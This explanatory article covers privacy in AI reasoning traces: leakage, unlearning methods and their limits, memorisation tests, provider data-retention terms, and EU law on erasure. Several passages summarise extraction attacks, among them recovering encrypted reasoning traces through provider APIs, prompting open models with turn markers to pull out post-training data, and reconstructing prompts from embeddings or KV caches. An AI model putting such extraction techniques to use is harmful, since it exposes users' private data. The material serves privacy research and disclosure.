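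For the larger Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, the leak rate in traces fell from 82% to 14%, but accuracy on a set of maths problems also fell, from 45% to 28%. The smallest model became worse at keeping passwords private, which Puerto and colleagues attribute partly to the small amount of training data. A developer with more data might lose less accuracy, although nobody has shown this yet. The training doesn't change traces already in storage.

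### Does it help to hide, summarise or encrypt a trace?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't show users the full reasoning of their leading models, partly to stop competitors from training on it. This keeps Ana's trace off her screen, which helps if someone borrows her laptop. But the operator may still have the text, and Ana can't check it, so she may not know there is anything to delete.

A summary gives Ana only a rough idea of a reasoning trace, so she couldn't rely on it to tell her whether the trace mentions her epilepsy. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) compares the summary that Anthropic provides for Claude Opus 4.8 with a recovered version of the full trace, using a problem from a mathematics competition. The summary describes a calculation with triangles, but the trace begins by recognising the problem and giving the answer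 from memory. This single example can't show how often summaries leave out something important.

A summary can also contain private information. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, the reasoning text from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained the sensitive conclusion in 68% of cases, compared with 82% to 90% for the three open models. Google doesn't release Gemini's full traces, so its figure may be lower partly because the visible text omits some of the reasoning.

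Encryption should offer stronger protection. The provider doesn't have to store the encrypted trace between turns if the customer's software keeps it and sends it back with the next message. But in August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported a weakness that had let ordinary customers of all three companies obtain readable versions of encrypted traces, including traces from other people's sessions. The researchers could not compare the recovered text with the originals, but its length closely matched the reasoning token counts the companies had reported.

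To see what such traces contain, the researchers collected 6,708 sessions that people had published online, mostly on code-sharing and dataset sites, and recovered 315,320 traces from them. Only 0.3% of the traces contained private information, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such trace. The private information from real users included 62 keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. These rates are for AI agent sessions that people chose to publish, and private conversations with an assistant may well contain more.

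Of the 704 private items from real users' sessions, 64 did not appear anywhere in the visible conversation. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some came from the assistant's memory, while others had been in the conversation until the user removed them before publishing it. In the second case, the user unknowingly published the removed details in encrypted form. Requests to clean up a session were also a common cause of leaks, because the model often listed the sensitive details in its hidden reasoning before removing them. If Ana asked her assistant to forget everything about her epilepsy, the reasoning trace could record the condition again.

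All the companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks afterwards. The companies had been slower to react to a related problem that another researcher disclosed in May 2026. He said they did not accept that it had any security implications. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced further measures against competitors who copy its models by collecting their output. Early evidence suggested that these measures had cut the amount of data collected by 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes them as protection for the hidden reasoning. However, the percentages refer to large-scale copying and don't measure how well a single user's trace is protected.

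Encrypted traces are still not safe to publish once this weakness is closed. A model must use the decrypted text to continue from it, so someone may find another way to make the model repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call such traces "semi-hidden" and advise people to remove them from any session they share. They also suggest tying each trace to the user and conversation it came from, or keeping traces on the provider's servers. Server storage would keep the text away from outsiders, but the provider would have one more record to find and erase when Ana deletes her chat.

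The provider can't delete encrypted copies stored on a customer's computer. It could destroy the key instead, but Ana's traces would need their own key, or other users' traces would become unusable too.

The remaining option is to delete each trace as soon as the model has answered, which several providers already support. The model then works without its earlier reasoning in the next turn, and anyone who later investigates what it did has one less record to use. The reason for Ana's night-shift request would be gone before she thought of deleting anything, unless the model had also put it in the email or saved it as a memory.

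## Does information unlearned by a model reappear in its reasoning?

A reasoning trace can draw on the model's weights as well as on the prompt. If the operator used Ana's conversation to train a model, the weights may hold some of what she wrote, and deleting the chat doesn't remove it from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her conversation, but doing that for every deletion request would cost far too much. Machine unlearning is a cheaper substitute, in which the operator adjusts the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data.

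Most methods do this by changing the model's weights to minimise the sum of two losses. A loss is a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour.

total loss = forget loss + γ × retain loss

The forget loss is computed on the data to be forgotten and falls as the model forgets it. The retain loss is computed on other data and rises if the model gets worse at it. Without the retain loss, a model that produced nonsense about everything would count as a success. γ sets the weight of the retain loss.

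One widely used method, representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), works on the hidden states of a single layer:

forget loss = average of |h(x) − c·u|², over texts to forget

retain loss = average of |h(x) − h₀(x)|², over texts to retain

h(x) is the model's hidden state for text x, h₀(x) is the original model's hidden state for the same text, u is a random vector and c sets its size. Suppose c·u is (6, 4) and the hidden state for a text to forget is (2, 1). The forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 4)² = 25. Training moves the state to (5, 4), which lowers the forget loss to 1. It also shifts the hidden state for an unrelated text from (1, 3) to (1, 2), which adds a retain loss of 1. With γ = 2, the total loss, which is the forget loss plus γ times the retain loss, falls from 25 to 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The later layers then receive near-random numbers for the forgotten text and can't use them to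 answer questions about it.

### Traces that give away forgotten answers

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied the unlearning method RMU to an open 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. RMU cut the share of correct answers from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

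They then had another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, sort the reasoning traces into four categories:

1. The trace is irrelevant to the question.
2. It adds facts or inferences relevant to the question or the answer.
3. It correctly rules out one or more wrong options.
4. It points to the correct answer, openly or by implication.

Only the first category counted as forgetting. RMU reduced the other three, which counted as leakage, from 72.5% of the traces to 19.7%. On a model with 14 billion parameters, they made up 31.2% after RMU. These percentages include traces that mention a relevant fact without getting any closer to the answer.

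Wang and colleagues tried to keep unlearned information out of the traces by stopping the model from reasoning. Starting each reply with an empty reasoning section left 18.9% of the smaller model's traces in the last three categories. Training the model to avoid words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce another round of reasoning, left 19.6%. The researchers explain that an empty section can suppress reasoning about maths or code, but has less control over answers in fields such as biology, which need little reasoning. The penalty on "wait" and "but" failed because the training applied it after short pieces of text, while models tend to use these words after reasoning for some time.

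Unlearning hazardous knowledge, which is spread over many documents and tested with multiple-choice questions, is very different from deleting one conversation at a person's request. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) came closer to such a request by using 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers about their life and work. GPT-4o wrote a reasoning trace for each question, modelled on DeepSeek-R1's traces about real authors. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on all 4,000 examples, then made it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model could not have learned about them anywhere else.

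Forgetting was scored from 0 to 1, separately for answers and traces. One method trained the model to answer "I don't know" but ignored the trace during training. When the model had to forget 1% of the data, this method scored 0.92 on answers and only 0.08 on traces, so the traces still contained details about the author even when the answer was "I don't know". Another method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the text it should forget less likely. When applied only to the traces, it scored 0.57 on answers and 0.46 on traces. Disrupting the reasoning made the answer harder to reach, but much of the information remained in both answers and traces.

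Unlearned facts also reappeared when the model skipped its reasoning. After four passes of training on direct refusals, one version seemed to have forgotten all of them when it reasoned normally. When its reasoning section was left empty, its answers again overlapped heavily with those it was supposed to have forgotten. An operator therefore has to test an unlearned model both with and without reasoning, because passing in one mode doesn't show that the information is gone from the weights.

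### Cleaner traces and what they cost

Wang and colleagues extended RMU to the traces in a method they call R2MU. It splits each text to forget into segments, has the model write a reasoning trace after each one, and pushes the hidden states of those traces towards the random vector too. A further loss keeps the hidden states for a set of worked maths problems close to the original model's:

total loss = RMU loss + α × trace loss + β × maths loss

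On the WMDP test, the share of traces with relevant information fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. Without the maths loss, the smaller model scored zero on three tests of difficult maths and science questions. With it, the average was 52.6%, almost the same as the original 52.7%. General knowledge fell more, as it had under plain RMU, from 53.0% to 46.4% on a broad test.

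These results don't show what the model writes when asked about the forgotten material. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, ran R2MU on the fictitious authors and found that at least 95% of the model's replies about them broke down into repeated or meaningless text, often without ever reaching an answer. The earlier tests could easily have missed this. Gibberish is irrelevant to the question, so it would fall into the first category and count as forgetting. The maths problems didn't touch the forgotten topics.

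In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem, and also found that unlearning by gradient ascent makes the model invent details about the person. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the right fact, which makes other words more likely, and these were mostly other facts rather than words of refusal. A model that had unlearned Ana's epilepsy this way might confidently write that she has diabetes.

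The GUARD method instead trains the model on what to write in place of the forgotten facts. A language model rewrites the original traces so that they begin naturally but end in uncertainty and a refusal. GUARD first finds a short sequence of extra input vectors that steers the unchanged model towards these rewritten traces, then adjusts the model's weights until the model writes them without the extra vectors.

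The table compares methods for making the 8-billion-parameter model forget 5% of the authors. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Response quality measures whether replies about the forgotten authors are complete, fluent and free of invented facts. The last column averages three general reasoning tests.

| Method | Answers forgotten | Traces forgotten | Response quality | Reasoning |
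|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| R2MU | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| GUARD | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

GUARD kept nearly all of the model's reasoning ability, and its trace score was between 0.60 and 0.70 across both models and all three amounts of forgetting. The score partly measures overlap with the original trace, so even a harmless trace loses points for restating the question, and these scores don't mean that 30% to 40% of the traces leaked. The 0.39 for R2MU is somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists identical reasoning scores for R2MU after unlearning a quite different set of data, possibly because of a copying error.

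GUARD takes several stages of training, and the operator has to stop at the right moment. The rewriting model also reads the traces that the operator wants to delete. Yan and colleagues used an OpenAI model to rewrite the traces, but the average score fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 when the target model rewrote its own, so the operator doesn't have to send them to another company. When an attacker spread the questions over three turns, the trace score fell from 0.62 to 0.58.

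REDaCT checks each reply before the user gets it, without changing the model's weights. A small classifier reads each sentence of the trace and marks those that contain forgotten information. REDaCT then cuts the trace just before the first marked sentence, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue from there. *STaR* (2026) had already described a method that checks and suppresses sensitive content at each reasoning step, also without changing the weights.

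Maccoby and Wang report that REDaCT removed the forgotten facts from every answer and scored at least 0.977 on traces. They used a language model as the judge, so this score can't be compared with GUARD's. Performance on other questions stayed within 0.016 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and response times rose by 5.9% for questions about forgotten authors and 0.8% for the rest. They didn't test difficult maths, but since the weights stay the same, REDaCT should affect maths reasoning only when the classifier gives a false positive.

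The overhead is low because the method doesn't remove anything from the model. In the largest test, the classifier marked at least one sentence in the model's first draft for each of the 400 questions about forgotten authors. A log of those drafts would have contained the forgotten facts each time, even though users saw only refusals.

### Did the model remember the fact or work it out?

An unlearned fact can appear in a reasoning trace even if the model no longer stores it. The model may have copied the fact from the prompt, as models often do with user data, or inferred it from a clue, such as inferring that a person has epilepsy from the anti-seizure drug they take. No unlearning method could prevent that inference without also removing information about the drug from the model.

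The tests don't fully separate these cases. The judge in Yoon and colleagues' study treats a fact as retained if the trace contains a memory, reconstruction or hint of it. In an example from Maccoby and Wang, someone asks what inspired the fictitious Kalkidan Abera to write about health. The trace describes her as an Ethiopian author known for health books, including *The Hidden Truth of the Leaky Gut*. The model could have taken the subject from the question and guessed the country from the name, but it could hardly have guessed the title.

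The same difficulty is greater with real people. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) made models unlearn Elon Musk, then asked multiple-choice questions that described him without naming him. Three unlearning methods had made Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, worse at answering direct questions about him. It still wrote his name in 90% to 94% of its reasoning traces and answered 58% to 69% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It named other well-known people in more than 74% of traces. It never named obscure people but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions about them correctly, so a filter that searches traces for a name would find nothing in those cases.

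The questions supplied clues, such as Musk's Hyperloop transport project. The unlearning data consisted of only 300 questions and answers about one of the most written-about people in the world. The model could still connect him with the clues, but this is weaker evidence about someone who appears in a single conversation. To check whether writing Musk's name mattered, Maharjan and Liu told the original model not to mention it in the trace. Accuracy fell to 63% on 50 questions the model had previously answered correctly. This suggests that writing the name helps the model find the answer, although following an extra instruction may account for some of the drop.

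Longer chains of reasoning give a model more ways to recover an unlearned fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models and found that forgotten facts could leak through questions that take several steps to answer. The facts were often easy to restore, sometimes more easily through these questions than through direct ones.

To test whether a model has memorized a text, researchers need to know how often it would produce the same text without having seen it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 similar ones from articles dated after training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text.

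| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, training passages | False-positive rate from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate (1.84%) is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate (7.54%). The model could not have memorised the later passages, so those matches occurred because the text was predictable. An experiment that used only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorised. Longer matches are rarer but much stronger evidence of memorisation.

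For a single text, Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. They score the text by how probable the model makes it, then score N similar texts that the model never saw:

p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a model memorised Ana's message. The operator collects 99 messages of the same kind and length that the model wasn't trained on. If none scores as high as Ana's, p = 1 / 100 = 0.01, which is good evidence that the model memorised hers. If 19 do, p = 20 / 100 = 0.20, and her message may just be easy to predict. A high p doesn't prove that the model forgot her message, because another prompt might make the model reproduce it.

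Memorised text can also be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The passages with the weakest evidence of memorisation were so improbable that the model would need around 10²¹ attempts to produce one.

Unlearning studies need a similar baseline, ideally the traces of a model that never saw the forgotten data. Yoon and colleagues provide one for answers. Their model's answers scored 0.40 for word overlap with the correct answers before it learned about the fictitious authors, and 0.74 afterwards. An unlearned model that scores 0.40 may therefore remember nothing. The trace scores in the main comparisons for R-TOFU, GUARD and REDaCT have no such baseline, so they can't measure how much of the remaining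 "leakage" is guesswork.

### Can a model repeat conversations from its training?

An operator that trains on users' chats would probably use them in post-training, the later stages that turn a general language model into an assistant. Barbero, Gu and colleagues showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) that models can repeat examples from these stages. They gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote a message that a user might have sent. They generated a million texts this way and used embeddings to find the closest match to each among 939,000 post-training examples.

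One generated maths problem had the same question and correct answer as a training example, but all four wrong options and a few of the surrounding words were different. Its embedding similarity to the original was 0.986, while a character-by-character comparison gave 0.70, below the usual threshold for memorised text. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character-by-character comparisons miss at least nine tenths of what can be extracted.

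Embedding similarity, by contrast, can overstate how much a model reveals. Even when the researchers left out the user marker, the closest training example had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.892 with the marker. With so many training examples, a newly invented problem may well resemble one of them, and the study has no matched set of unseen examples to show how often that happens. A similar meaning is also not enough to show a privacy leak if the name and the diagnosis are missing.

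Some matches were exact, however. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers rather than having the model copy them), repeated a training question about dividing polynomials word for word, then wrote its own reasoning and gave the correct answer. Both models are open, and the attack requires control of the turn markers, which providers of closed models normally don't allow. The extracted examples were mostly exercises rather than private chats.

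*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction increases sharply when a fact is repeated in the training data, but the number of repetitions at which this starts varies between models and even between training runs. Ana's single message is therefore less likely to be extracted than a fact she mentions in dozens of chats, but an operator can't assume any fixed number of repetitions is safe.

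### Old traces stay in the log

Unlearning changes the model but not the files stored alongside it. After an operator removes Ana's conversation from the weights, the trace of her night-shift request still records that she has epilepsy. If the software later includes that trace in a prompt, the unlearned model can read about her epilepsy.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) argues that agents, AI systems that use tools and keep a memory, may find forgotten information again in a summary or index, or by following a link saved during an earlier task. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested what happens when someone deletes a stored record while an agent is working. Deleting the record alone made no difference, because the information was still in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. When the software tracked which text depended on the record, it could recompute only the affected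 parts, which took 133 tokens instead of the 1,235 needed for a full restart.

*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a loop it calls backflow, in which someone clears an agent's memory, the model reproduces the deleted content from its weights, and the agent can then save it as a new memory. The operator has to remove the content from both the weights and the stored records, or one can restore the other.

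Unlearning also creates new records. The operator needs Ana's deleted message to calculate the forget loss, so it has to keep a copy until training ends. R2MU and GUARD also make the model write new reasoning traces about the material to be forgotten. REDaCT trains its classifier on sentences marked as leaks, and the classifier has to stay in use for as long as the model does. Someone who obtained the classifier might be able to test guesses about Ana by checking which sentences it flags.

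The operator therefore has to erase these working copies as well as the old traces. If it misses one and later trains a new model on its logs, that model could learn about Ana's epilepsy.

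## What do deletion policies and the law count as deleted?

Anthropic lets users of its assistant, Claude, decide whether the company may train models on their chats. If Ana had agreed and later deleted her conversation, Anthropic would leave it out of future training, but it would still be part of any training already in progress and any model already trained, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

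Providers' terms mostly describe what happens to the chat. European privacy law covers any information about an identifiable person, in any form, so it can require an operator to erase records that are not listed in the terms.

### What happens to a deleted chat?

OpenAI and Anthropic both remove a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and say they erase it from their systems within 30 days. Google says deletion generally takes about two months, often including a recovery period of up to a month in case someone removed the data by mistake. It also says encrypted backups can hold data for up to six months.

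The companies also differ on chats that nobody deletes. ChatGPT keeps them until the user or a workspace policy removes them. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini deletes them after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn off automatic deletion. The table compares the terms for personal accounts.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
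| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | About two months; up to six months in backups |
| Flagged chat | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Safety scores | No period given | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged | No period given |
| Copies kept to improve models | De-identified chats are exempt from the 30-day limit | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
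| Memory | User deletes it separately; logs of deleted memories last up to 30 days | User can review and edit it | Deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers |
| Reasoning traces | Not named | Not named | Named as "model thinking steps" |
| Embeddings and hidden states | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Several exceptions depend on separating a chat from the user's account. OpenAI exempts chats that it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from an account. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed chats even if the user deletes the originals. Ana's message begins with "I'm Ana Ruiz", so removing her account number would not hide who wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in these terms how they handle names in the text.

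Memory takes more work to clear. To remove a remembered fact, OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check their files, connected apps and other chats. Even with memory turned off, ChatGPT may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. If a user deletes an email that Gemini has drawn on, the deletion may take days to affect Gemini's answers. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how users can review and edit what Claude has saved.

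The terms for ChatGPT and Claude don't name the embeddings, traces or hidden states that a chat may produce. The companies may keep these records, erase them with the chat, or never store them, but a user can't tell which from the terms. Google lists more of what it collects, including chat summaries, "personalized insights" and thinking steps. But it gives no separate retention period for thinking steps, so a Gemini user can't be sure that a trace is deleted with its chat.

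### What does zero data retention leave behind?

AI companies name more of these records in their terms for businesses that build on their models through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model and receive answers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The logs may contain prompts and responses, along with "metadata derived from that customer content", such as classifier outputs.

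Anthropic's standard limit for API data is also 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Its *API and data retention* says instead that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except with its most capable models. That passage seems to describe what each feature needs to store to work, while the 30 days apply to the service as a whole.

Some customers can get zero data retention, which means that the provider, with some exceptions, doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. Suppose Ana uses a chatbot run by an epilepsy charity that has zero data retention. The arrangement binds only the provider, so the charity can still keep her whole conversation in its own database.

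What the provider keeps depends partly on which functions the charity uses. OpenAI can compute an embedding of Ana's message under zero data retention, but its hosted vector stores aren't eligible. If the charity stores the embedding in one, OpenAI keeps it until the charity deletes it. Anthropic's zero data retention also excludes uploaded files and batch jobs, but it covers the reasoning feature, so Anthropic should not store the trace after it returns the answer.

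KV caches can remain for a short time. OpenAI may keep encrypted keys and values for up to 24 hours in storage attached to its graphics processors. Anthropic keeps its cache in memory. Google's cloud service, which sells access to Gemini and other models, also stores keys and values in memory at first. If the memory fills up, the service writes them to durable storage for up to 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

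Google Cloud counts this derived data as customer data. The durable cache is on by default for supported models, though customers can turn it off. They can't encrypt it with their own keys. Someone with the model's weights can often reconstruct the prompt from a KV cache, so a recoverable copy of Ana's message could exist for up to a day after the model answers.

Safety scores can remain much longer than the content they were computed from. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from its abuse logs, but this wording leaves open whether classifier outputs are also excluded.

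Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged conversation for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention. OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must notify the customer in writing, and can then keep and review content that its classifiers flag.

For most of its own models, Google Cloud may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, although customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For one Google model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days and turn them into "anonymized shingles". A shingle is usually a short run of words that overlaps with the next one. Google doesn't explain how it anonymises them. Removing an account number wouldn't be enough for a shingle such as "I'm Ana Ruiz",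 because the text itself contains a name.

Further exceptions apply to the most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for these models, even for most customers who previously had zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Many businesses objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that puts the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a similar system in August.

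In both systems, "zero" describes what the provider holds. Under Anthropic's technical terms, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. If the charity used one of these systems, Ana's conversation would still be stored in the charity's cloud account, and a thief would have to break into that account instead of the provider's to steal it.

Ana's employer could also keep a copy if she used a Claude account from work. Anthropic gives organisations access to records of how their staff use Claude. These include transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines in some of its apps, such as its coding tool. The transcripts last for six years unless the organisation sets another period.

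### Why can a deleted embedding stay on the disk?

When a customer deletes a vector store hosted by OpenAI, the company removes it from its servers 30 days later. An operator that runs its own vector database has no such schedule and depends on the software's clean-up process, which may not start for a long time.

Qdrant, a widely used vector database, stores embeddings in blocks called segments. According to its documentation, a delete command only marks an entry as deleted (a soft deletion), because rewriting a segment after every deletion would be slow. A clean-up process later rebuilds the segment without the marked entries. By default, it does so only when a segment has at least 1,000 embeddings and more than 20% of them are marked.

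If Ana's embedding is in a segment of 100,000 entries, the operator would have to delete about 20,000 of them before this process removed hers. Other maintenance, such as merging small segments, might remove it sooner. In a database with few deletions, the embedding could stay on the disk for years.

PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, can also store embeddings with an extension called pgvector. Its clean-up process, called vacuuming, normally starts by itself when the number of deleted or outdated rows exceeds this threshold:

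50 + 20% of the rows in the table

For a table of 100,000 rows, the threshold is 50 + 20,000 = 20,050. Vacuuming frees the space for new data but may not overwrite the old bytes immediately. Weaviate, another vector database, repairs its search graph every five minutes by default. A delete command can therefore have very different effects in products that do the same job. Operators can lower the thresholds or start the clean-up themselves.

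None of this changes the backups. If an operator restores an old backup, Ana's embedding becomes searchable again unless the operator repeats her deletion. To do that, the operator needs a list of past deletions. The list can contain entry numbers instead of text, but it still shows that someone deleted something and when.

Large providers delete copies of data in stages. Google Cloud first marks data for deletion, waits for any recovery period to end, and then removes the data from active systems and later from backups. OpenAI's backups may hold a file from a user's ChatGPT library for up to 30 days after it is deleted. Neither company explains in these policies how it cleans up the search index of a vector database.

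### When is a derived record personal data?

If Ana lives in Spain, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects her data. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified directly, for example by name, or indirectly, for example by an account number or a combination of facts.

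Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's introductory text, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the operator or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. If no one is identifiable from the information, it is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

Whether stored data identifies a person is a separate question from whether someone can recover the original text from it. Ana's safety score of 0.04 for self-harm is personal data if the operator stores it next to her account number. The same is true of her embedding, even if nobody can invert it. But if someone recovers a lentil soup recipe word for word from an embedding with no account number, the recipe may not identify anyone.

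An embedding of Ana's message without her account number is the harder case. The message contains her name, and attacks using inexpensive tools have recovered some short messages exactly from their embeddings. Under Recital 26, an operator would have to consider such attacks before calling the embedding anonymous, and reassess it as the attacks improve, because the test includes technological developments.

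Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain situations, such as when the operator no longer needs the data or the person withdraws the consent the operator relied on. Operators normally have a month to respond to a request and can take two more if it is complex.

The right has exceptions. An operator can refuse to erase data that it needs for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation under EU or national law, or for establishing or defending legal claims. Other exceptions cover public health and some archives and research. The operator would have to show that an exception covers the particular record. For example, a duty to log what a system did doesn't automatically justify keeping every embedding.

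The GDPR doesn't define erasure, and regulators have allowed some flexibility. In 2018 Austria's data protection authority accepted that an organisation can meet an erasure request by anonymising the data. Britain's regulator, which applies a very similar law, recognises that deleted data may stay in backups until new data overwrites it. Until then, the organisation has to put the data "beyond use", which means not using it for any other purpose. An embedding that still appears in search results is plainly in use. If it is marked as deleted and searches ignore it, it is closer to a backup, but the operator would find it hard to justify keeping it with no date set for its removal.

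### Can the same record be personal for one company and not another?

*EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected the comments, replaced the commenters' names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names.

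The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB argued that the comments weren't personal data once they reached Deloitte.

The Court held that pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for every holder. The data were personal for the SRB because it had the names, and would be personal for Deloitte only if the firm could reasonably identify the people. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so that duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them. The case concerned a separate law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

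Suppose Ana's operator replaces her account number with a random code and sends her embedding to a company that runs a vector database. The embedding is still personal data for the operator, which can match the code to her account. It is less clear whether the vendor can identify her, because her name may still be recoverable from the embedding. If the operator sent only a safety score with the same code, the vendor would have a much better argument that it holds no personal data.

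Ana's right against the operator doesn't depend on the answer. The operator knows whose embedding it is, so it has to arrange for the vendor to erase the copy too.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It also wouldn't become personal data for that organisation just because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. In February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it went further than the Court's ruling and would weaken protection.

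The proposal would make it more important whether the holder of embeddings is able to invert them. A vendor might argue that it lacks the training data or expertise to do so. That argument is weak when attack software is public and query access to the embedding model is for sale, but it might succeed when the embeddings come from a private model that the vendor can't query.

### Are weights and hidden states different?

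Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights contain no personal data. In its view, training breaks texts into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, so the weights no longer hold information about a particular person. It argued that extracting training text from a model, though it may be possible, can take disproportionate effort. It concluded that people can't demand the erasure of data from the weights, but can still exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs.

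The EDPB took a more cautious position in Opinion 28/2024, published that December at the request of Ireland's authority. It concluded that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and have to assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of getting such data by querying the model, even by accident. As under Recital 26, regulators have to consider all the means the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

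Studies of memorised text fit this case-by-case approach better than a general rule, because some passages are far easier to extract than others. The Hamburg paper is more convincing about a message that appeared once in the training data than about a passage that appeared hundreds of times.

Both documents are about what a model retains from training. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a hidden state is a different case because it comes from one prompt. Their method recovered short prompts exactly from stored states, so they regard a system that keeps such states as keeping the user's text. They mention a leaked KV cache as one way an attacker could get the data.

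Their argument is strong when an operator holds a full set of hidden states, since it also has the weights. It is weaker when only the last token's state is stored, because nobody has efficiently recovered long prompts from that state alone. It is also weaker for a holder without the weights, who may be unable to use the method at all. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the same file of hidden states could therefore be personal data for the operator but not for a thief without the weights, though that wouldn't help the operator refuse Ana's request.

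The Hamburg paper also discusses embeddings, but there the word refers to the vectors that a model learns for individual tokens during training. An operator therefore can't rely on the paper to claim that a stored embedding of Ana's message is anonymous.

### When a court or a buyer wants the chats

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to erase. The order overrode the deletion promises that OpenAI had made to most of its users. The New York Times was suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for users.

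According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and appealed the order.

Many users learned of the order only in June. VentureBeat reported that one post complaining that deleted chats were "actually not deleted" got more than a million views. Someone in Ana's position could not have noticed the change, because her deleted chats would still have disappeared as usual. The order changed only what happened on OpenAI's servers.

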